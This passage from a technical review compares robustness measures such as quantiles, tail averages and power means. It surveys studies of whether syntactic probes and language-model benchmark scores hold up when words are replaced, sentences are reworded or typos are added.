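One could test for a trade-off in practice by training several probes on the same vectors, with different shares of perturbed sentences in the training data. If the worst-case drop shrank only when accuracy on ordinary sentences fell, that would be evidence of a trade-off. If both improved at first as the share of perturbed sentences rose, the original probes had been trained on too few of them.

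### Between the mean and the maximum

In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues think people usually want something between the two extremes. They favour the power mean described earlier, which moves from the mean to the maximum as its exponent $q$ grows. The other measure described earlier is a quantile. It ignores the most harmful perturbations, and Robey and colleagues call the ignored share the tolerance, ρ. A third option is the tail average, the mean of the largest drops, such as the top 20%. Robey and colleagues train their networks with a measure of this kind because it is easier to optimise than a quantile.

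Suppose ten replacements in an eleven-word sentence cause drops in UUAS of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. With ρ = 10%, the quantile excludes the 0.6 and equals 0.2. The table compares the quantile with the other measures, and shows how they all change if the 0.6 should have been 0.1, or if one of the 0.2 drops were 0.6.

| Measure | Original drops | 0.6 corrected to 0.1 | A second drop of 0.6 |
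|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Power mean, $q=4$ | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Quantile, ρ = 10% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Maximum | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The correction changes every measure except the quantile, which makes the quantile attractive when a few perturbations may be faulty. But the quantile is also unaffected by a single genuine failure, however severe, and it jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 when there are two. The tail average changes more gradually and reflects every large drop, including any caused by faulty perturbations.

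Power means are harder to interpret, since it is not obvious what guarantee a user gets from $q=4$. They also require non-negative values. With $q=2$, a drop of −0.2, which is an improvement in the score, counts the same as a drop of 0.2. Applying the power mean to the share of links that the probe gets wrong, instead of to the drop, avoids this problem because that share is never negative.

The average worst-case drop of La Malfa and colleagues is close to a quantile. If a search tries $k$ random perturbations of a sentence, on average $1/(k+1)$ of all possible perturbations will be worse than the worst one it finds. That is half with one try, 9% with ten and 1% with 100. They don't state $k$, so the tolerance is also unstated. Reporting a quantile with a fixed ρ would solve this problem, because it would not rise steadily with extra tries.

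For tasks with a single right answer, such as root identification, Robey and colleagues' version is simple. It is the share of inputs for which the model is right on at least $1-\rho$ of the perturbations. They trained image networks for this goal and compared them with others on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Unaltered images | Right on at least 99% of random changes | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
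| Adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| For most random changes | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Their network did best on images with random changes and lost almost no ordinary accuracy, but an attacker could fool it nearly every time. It would be a poor choice for a security system but a reasonable one for a task in which the changes are random.

The geometry of random directions helps to explain why this robustness reduced accuracy so little. In 768 dimensions, only about 1% of random changes up to a given size move a vector more than a twelfth of that size towards a flat boundary. Being robust to the other 99% is therefore much easier than being robust to every change. Robey and colleagues prove that, in a simple model with two classes, the loss of accuracy shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows if the tolerance is fixed above zero, but not if it is exactly zero.

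The same reduction does not apply to word replacements, because they are few and do not point in random directions. A quantile for them also depends on how often each replacement occurs. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for when these frequencies are unknown. If a researcher gives every replacement equal weight, the number of replacements limits the choice of tolerance. With ten replacements, any tolerance below 10% gives the maximum, so a researcher needs at least 100 replacements for a 1% tolerance to give anything else.

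## What do the measures show about syntax in newer language models?

On average, probes can still recover much of a sentence's syntax from a model's vectors when invented words replace real ones. This result is milder than the "brittle" verdict of La Malfa and colleagues, although the clearest figures come from older models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2). Most tests of newer chatbots measure whether answers stay correct when the question is reworded. Accuracy usually drops by a few percentage points on average in these tests, but this does not show whether the model's representation of syntax has changed.

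### Sentences with invented words

A probe trained on ordinary text might link "dog" to "chased" because dogs often chase things, without using the grammar of the sentence. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) removed such word associations by using nonsense "Jabberwocky" sentences. For example, "The dog chased a cat" might become "The florp chased a blick", which has the same syntax tree but no clear meaning.

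They trained probes on normal sentences from EWT, the web text that La Malfa and colleagues also used. In the test sentences, they replaced every word for which they had an invented word of the same grammatical form, for example swapping a plural noun for an invented plural noun. Each sentence had only one altered version, so the result is an average-case drop.

One of their probes, the perceptron probe, computes distances between pairs of words as the structural probe does, but it is trained to get the links right rather than the distances. Its UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. All three models still beat every baseline, and BERT beat context-free vectors combined with word positions by 20.4 points.

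The structural probe, scored by the Spearman correlation between true and predicted distances, gave a less favourable result. The baseline was a fixed tree for each sentence length, built from the most common links. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next. Much of the evidence for the structure therefore disappears when measured by correlation, although the structure mostly survives when measured by UUAS.

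Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax. The fault may lie with the probes, which were trained on sentences in which meaning was a useful clue. A fairer test would also train the probes on invented words, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had too few to do this. Invented words also give any reader less information. Someone who sees "blicks" for the first time has to use its position to tell whether it is a plural noun or a verb.

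These results weaken the case that the vectors caused the drops La Malfa and colleagues found. In their 2023 version, replacing two words with random ones lowered BERT's UUAS by 0.18 to 0.28, depending on the layer. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell usually replaced many more words, but the average loss was only 0.154.

The probes are a likely reason, since La Malfa and colleagues' probes process the whole sentence at once and the perceptron probe does not. The unstated number of tries may also matter. Running both kinds of probe on the same altered sentences would distinguish between these explanations. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) has suitable sentences in several languages.

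*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a different kind of evidence about newer models by examining which components, such as individual neurons, matter for judging sentences. It compares hierarchical grammars, whose rules depend on phrase structure, with linear ones, whose rules depend on word positions. The components that process hierarchical English grammars overlap strongly with those that process hierarchical grammars made of invented words. The paper concludes that these components respond mainly to the structure of the grammar and only slightly to meaning. This suggests that the models use largely the same components for nonsense, but they could still be less accurate on it, even if the components were identical.

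### Long links and misleading neighbours

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tests whether links between unexpected words are the hardest for a probe to recover, as would be expected if odd words were the main problem for probes. The paper uses Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. It measures how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the word in its context, and checks which links of the true syntax tree a probe recovers.

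Surprisal made almost no difference on ordinary web text. Links between words were much harder to recover when the words were far apart or deep in the tree. At a depth of ten, the trained probes did about as well as the raw distances between the vectors.

Diego-Simón and colleagues infer that probes should work better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deeply nested ones. But they did not test invented words, and surprisal is an imperfect substitute. A real word in an unexpected place still has a familiar meaning and usually a familiar part of speech. This may be why surprisal had little effect in their tests, while invented words lowered scores by 15 points elsewhere.

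They also built 80,000 artificial sentences in which they could vary one feature at a time. Adding adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lengthens the link between "mouse" and "moves" without removing it. At a distance of three words, the probes' accuracy on this link was already about 0.4 lower.

A single prepositional phrase could cause an error. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys", and it produced more wrong trees than correct ones. It did worse when the nearby noun matched the subject in number, so that the verb could have agreed with either. Ungrammatical verb forms also increased errors. BERT, which reads the sentence in both directions, had somewhat less trouble.

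A few well-chosen constructions reveal more about this weakness than an average or a search over synonyms, both of which would probably miss it. An average over ordinary text gives it little weight because most links in such text join neighbouring words. Replacing words one for one keeps every link the same length, so even an exhaustive search for the worst synonym would never turn a short link into a long one.

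### Do probe scores predict grammatical behaviour?

A drop in a probe's score would matter more if it predicted the model's grammatical mistakes, but Agarwal and colleagues found no significant link between the two across 32 models. Their pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences came from BLiMP, a standard collection with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs.

The details show how strong this negative result is. They fitted the line

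$$\text{accuracy on BLiMP}=\beta_0+\beta_1\times\text{UUAS}.$$

For the structural probe, $\beta_1$ was 0.133, so a model with ten points more UUAS would be expected to choose the grammatical sentence 1.3 points more often. With 32 models, the p-value of 0.117 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.30. The data are compatible with no link, but also with a gain of three points in accuracy for every ten points of UUAS. For a third probe, which predicts which word each word depends on, the estimated slope was zero.

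Agarwal and colleagues then looked at 13 grammatical phenomena separately. Tree scores were significantly linked to only one of them, whether a word like "himself" agrees with the noun it refers to. They doubt even this link, because a control probe's scores significantly predicted how well models handled irregular word forms. They had trained that probe to predict distances between GloVe vectors, which contain no information about a sentence's syntax, so a correlation with a single phenomenon can arise without any syntax in the probe.

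A model's trees were not usually better on the sentences where it chose correctly. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with a significantly higher UUAS on the pairs they got right.

For the hardest cases, the match rate of 40 to 60% described earlier is about what we would expect if the probe's success were unrelated to the model's. For example, if the probe finds the crucial link 60% of the time and the model independently chooses correctly 60% of the time, both succeed in 36% of cases and both fail in 16%, so they match in 52%.

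This does not mean that the vectors contain no information about grammar. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for grammaticality itself instead of the tree. They tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be:

1. Take the model's vectors for a set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, usually at the final punctuation mark, and centre them on zero.
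2. Compute the average vector of the grammatical sentences, $\mu^1$, and of the ungrammatical ones, $\mu^0$.
3. Take the difference, $\theta=\mu^1-\mu^0$.
4. Classify a new sentence with vector $x$ as grammatical if $\theta^{\top}x>0$.

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions and the averages are (0.3, 0.1) and (−0.3, −0.1). Then $\theta$ is (0.6, 0.2). A new sentence at (0.2, −0.1) gives 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10, so the probe classifies it as grammatical.

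The probe counted as a success only if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least five points. Li and Kim also checked the word just before the error. In "These dogs likes to jump", nothing is wrong until "likes", so a probe that seemed to succeed at "dogs" would be detecting something other than grammar. Results at that position stayed within about three points of chance.

Li and Kim found that a wide range of models clearly separate the vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The direction that separates them for one kind of error often works for other kinds and, to some degree, for other languages. Properties such as plausibility could not fully explain the separation.

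These results are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues. To reject "These dogs likes", a model needs to represent that "dogs" is plural and that the verb should agree with it, but it does not need a full syntax tree that a linear probe can recover. However, Li and Kim included only models that did better than chance on BLiMP, so finding grammaticality in these models' vectors does not show that the models use this direction when they choose between sentences.

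Both studies use unperturbed sentences, so they don't show whether a drop in a probe's score coincides with a drop in grammatical performance. A test could make the same replacement in both sentences of a pair, changing "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump" to "These hounds like to jump" and "These hounds likes to jump". If the probe no longer linked "hounds" to "like", the next step would be to check whether the model also began to rate the ungrammatical sentence higher. If the two changes occurred together across many pairs, the drop in the probe's score would be much better evidence about the model.

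### One new wording of each question

Tests of chatbots are based only on their answers, not on their vectors. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models two altered versions of each question. A language model made one version by replacing words with synonyms, and the other by changing the sentence structure but keeping the words, for instance by turning an active sentence into a passive one. A parser first checked which of eight structural changes were possible.

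They compared accuracy on the original questions with accuracy on each altered set, so the figures are average-case drops, with one try per question for each type of change. The table shows the results in percentage points for some of the newer and larger models and one small one. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In SQuAD, models have to find an answer in a passage, and the F1 score measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

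| Model | MMLU accuracy | Drop, synonyms | Drop, new structure | SQuAD F1 | Drop, synonyms | Drop, new structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0 | 9.3 | 1.8 | 89.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9 | 8.8 | 2.1 | 94.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 85.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 1.6 | 92.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 87.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

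Across all 23 models, synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.7 points and new syntactic structures lowered it by 1.6. Kostić and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract understanding of grammar.

The large effect of synonyms on MMLU may come mostly from questions that the rewriting made faulty. In the paper's own example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option changes from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". Someone who knows these theories might not recognise them under the new names. The rewriting model had instructions to preserve technical terms but did not follow them here.

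The SQuAD results support this explanation. There, the rewriting had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, and synonyms lowered F1 only slightly more than new structures did (3.4 points compared with 2.7).

The small effect of new structures is also weak evidence that the models ignore grammar, because the correct answer stayed the same.

Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU when words were replaced with synonyms, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and the drop. On the other two tests, larger models tended to lose less. The MMLU result partly reflects larger models' higher starting scores. Guessing among four options gives 25%. Gemini 2.5 Flash started about 60 points above that and lost 15% of this margin, while Llama-3.2-3B started 33 points above it and lost 21%.

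The models' rankings changed less than their scores. Kostić and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. With 23 models there are 253 pairs. Synonyms gave a τ of 0.98 on MMLU, so only two or three pairs swapped. The lowest τ was 0.87, or about 16 swaps, for new structures on SQuAD and on AMEGA, a test of medical advice. Many of the swaps were probably between models with nearly equal scores.

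### The worst type of change

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, report the largest drop within each of four groups of changes:

- Word-level changes, such as typos, missing small words or extra spaces.
- Padding, such as quotation marks or blank lines around the question.
- Additions, such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
- Paraphrases, which replace words, change the syntax or reword freely.

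The worst perturbation type is the one with the lowest accuracy averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. It is chosen for the whole dataset, rather than by finding the worst wording of each question.

The newest models in the main test were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025. Claude lost 6.5 points under its worst word-level change (extra spaces), and GPT-5 lost 9.3 under its worst (typos). Each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo.

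When the questions were paraphrased, Claude lost at most 0.4 points, but GPT-5 lost 4.8 when the words changed and 5.7 when the syntax changed. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so these figures may not describe its normal performance. Most of the open models lost about a point or less. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may be robust to such changes, or that a language model's paraphrases may be easier to understand than the original questions.

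Both studies tested Llama-3.3-70B. Synonyms lowered its MMLU score by 9.3 points in the test by Kostić and colleagues, but lowered its average score on the six benchmarks used by Romanou and colleagues by only 0.8 points. Romanou and colleagues describe their paraphrases as rewordings of the question, and annotators rated about 98% of them 4 or 5 out of 5. The studies used different sets of questions, but the gap again suggests that rewriting the answer options caused much of the larger drop.

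Romanou and colleagues publish the result for each type of change, so one can also calculate the mean drop and compare the two measures. The table does this for the six word-level changes, giving each the same weight:

| Model | Mean drop | Drop under the worst type |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.7 | 7.1 |
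| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 | 9.4 |

The two columns rank 8 of the 28 model pairs differently. Qwen3-8B looks more robust than Llama-3.1-70B on the mean but less robust under the worst type. Its losses come almost entirely from typos and missing words, while Llama-3.1-70B also loses on extra spaces. GPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B lose the most on both measures. Some of the differences are small enough that other benchmarks might reverse them.

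The test by Cao and colleagues described earlier did use the worst wording of each request, and there too the mean and the worst case led to different conclusions about the two Llama-2 models.

Romanou and colleagues also measure how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The total variance is the sum of the variance between questions, which arises because some are harder than others, and the average variance between wordings of the same question. The brittleness score Π is the second part divided by the total. It was about half for most open models and above a quarter for the commercial ones.

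Π measures sensitivity, because it treats a switch from wrong to right the same as a switch from right to wrong. It can also be high for a model that almost never fails. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 questions correctly in every wording, and answers the last one correctly in half of its wordings. Its accuracy is 99.5%, but its Π is about 50%, because all the variation comes from that one question.

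Together with average accuracy, however, Π puts a limit on worst-case performance. Let μ be the average accuracy over all wordings of a benchmark's questions, and let $a$ be the share of questions that the model gets right in every wording. All its errors fall on the other questions, on which its average accuracy is

$$m=\frac{\mu-a}{1-a}.$$

For a given $m$, the variance between wordings is greatest when the model does equally well on all of these other questions. It can therefore be at most $(1-a)\,m(1-m)$, which equals $(1-\mu)\,m$. By definition it is also $\Pi\,\mu(1-\mu)$. So $m$ must be at least $\Pi\mu$, which gives

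$$a\le\frac{\mu(1-\Pi)}{1-\Pi\mu}.$$

A model with an average accuracy of 65% and a Π of one half can therefore get at most 48% of the questions right in every wording, at least 17 points below its average. The true figure could be much lower. The wordings include heavy typos and padding, so this limit is weak evidence about how the model handles ordinary rephrasing.

A large drop can also be unrelated to how a model represents syntax. When Romanou and colleagues split words in programming tasks, the models copied the broken words into their programs. A model might name a variable "numbe r", and the program would fail even though its logic was right.

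### Changes in both directions

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing grammar because some of its changes alter the correct answer, such as adding a negation or swapping two names, so that "Bob sued Bill" becomes "Bill sued Bob". People then checked whether the correct answer had changed. Each type of change has about 100 altered examples per task.

Their score is the share of examples on which the model's success changes:

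$$U=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|m_i-o_i|.$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if the model is right on the original example and 0 if it is wrong, and $m_i$ is the same for the altered example. One task uses a score between 0 and 1 instead. $U$ is a mean over examples, with one try per example. It measures the sensitivity of success, like the Robust Relative score for computer code described earlier. It does not penalize a model that correctly changes its answer when the right answer changes, but it also does not penalize a model that is wrong both times.

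The table gives $U$ for the two reasoning models tested, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. "Word choice" includes synonyms, broader or narrower terms, idioms and invented words.

| Task | Active to passive (GPT-5 / R1) | Word choice (GPT-5 / R1) | Negation (GPT-5 / R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to whom a pronoun refers | 9.5 / 15.8 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 22.4 / 30.6 |
| Finding names in a text | 8.3 / 11.3 | 8.5 / 9.4 | 10.5 / 15.2 |
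| School mathematics | 1.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 7.0 / 9.0 |
| Following instructions | 6.0 / 15.0 | 7.1 / 7.1 | 23.0 / 23.0 |

Switching to the passive hardly affected mathematics but had a larger effect on the pronoun task. This is plausible, since the passive changes which person comes first and which is the subject. GPT-5 was much less sensitive to this change than BERT, which had a $U$ of 35.8 on the pronoun task.

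These figures are the percentage of examples on which a model's success changed in either direction, not the drop in its accuracy. GPT-5's 9.5 means that its success changed on about 9 of 95 examples. If five of those went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, its accuracy fell by only one point. With so few examples, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the difference between GPT-5 and R1 on this test could be due to chance.

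In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that natural changes, such as new syntax or style, generally do more damage than spelling errors and other corruptions. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with typos among the worst changes and paraphrases mostly harmless. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the tests are designed. *FLUKE* makes as few changes as possible, while *Brittlebench* puts typos in about half the words. *FLUKE* also includes negations that reverse the correct answer, and it counts gains in performance as well as losses. Neither result gives a general ranking of which changes are hardest for language models.

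Swapping two people is the *FLUKE* test that depends most directly on syntax, because the words stay the same and only their roles change. On the pronoun task, the swap changed whether GPT-5 answered correctly in 16.7% of examples. GPT-5 may have misread who did what to whom, or it may have read the roles correctly and then chosen the wrong person for the pronoun. A probe for grammatical role could help separate these explanations, but it needs the model's vectors, which OpenAI does not publish for GPT-5. With an open model, one could test whether the probe still recovers the roles from the same sentences when the model answers wrongly.
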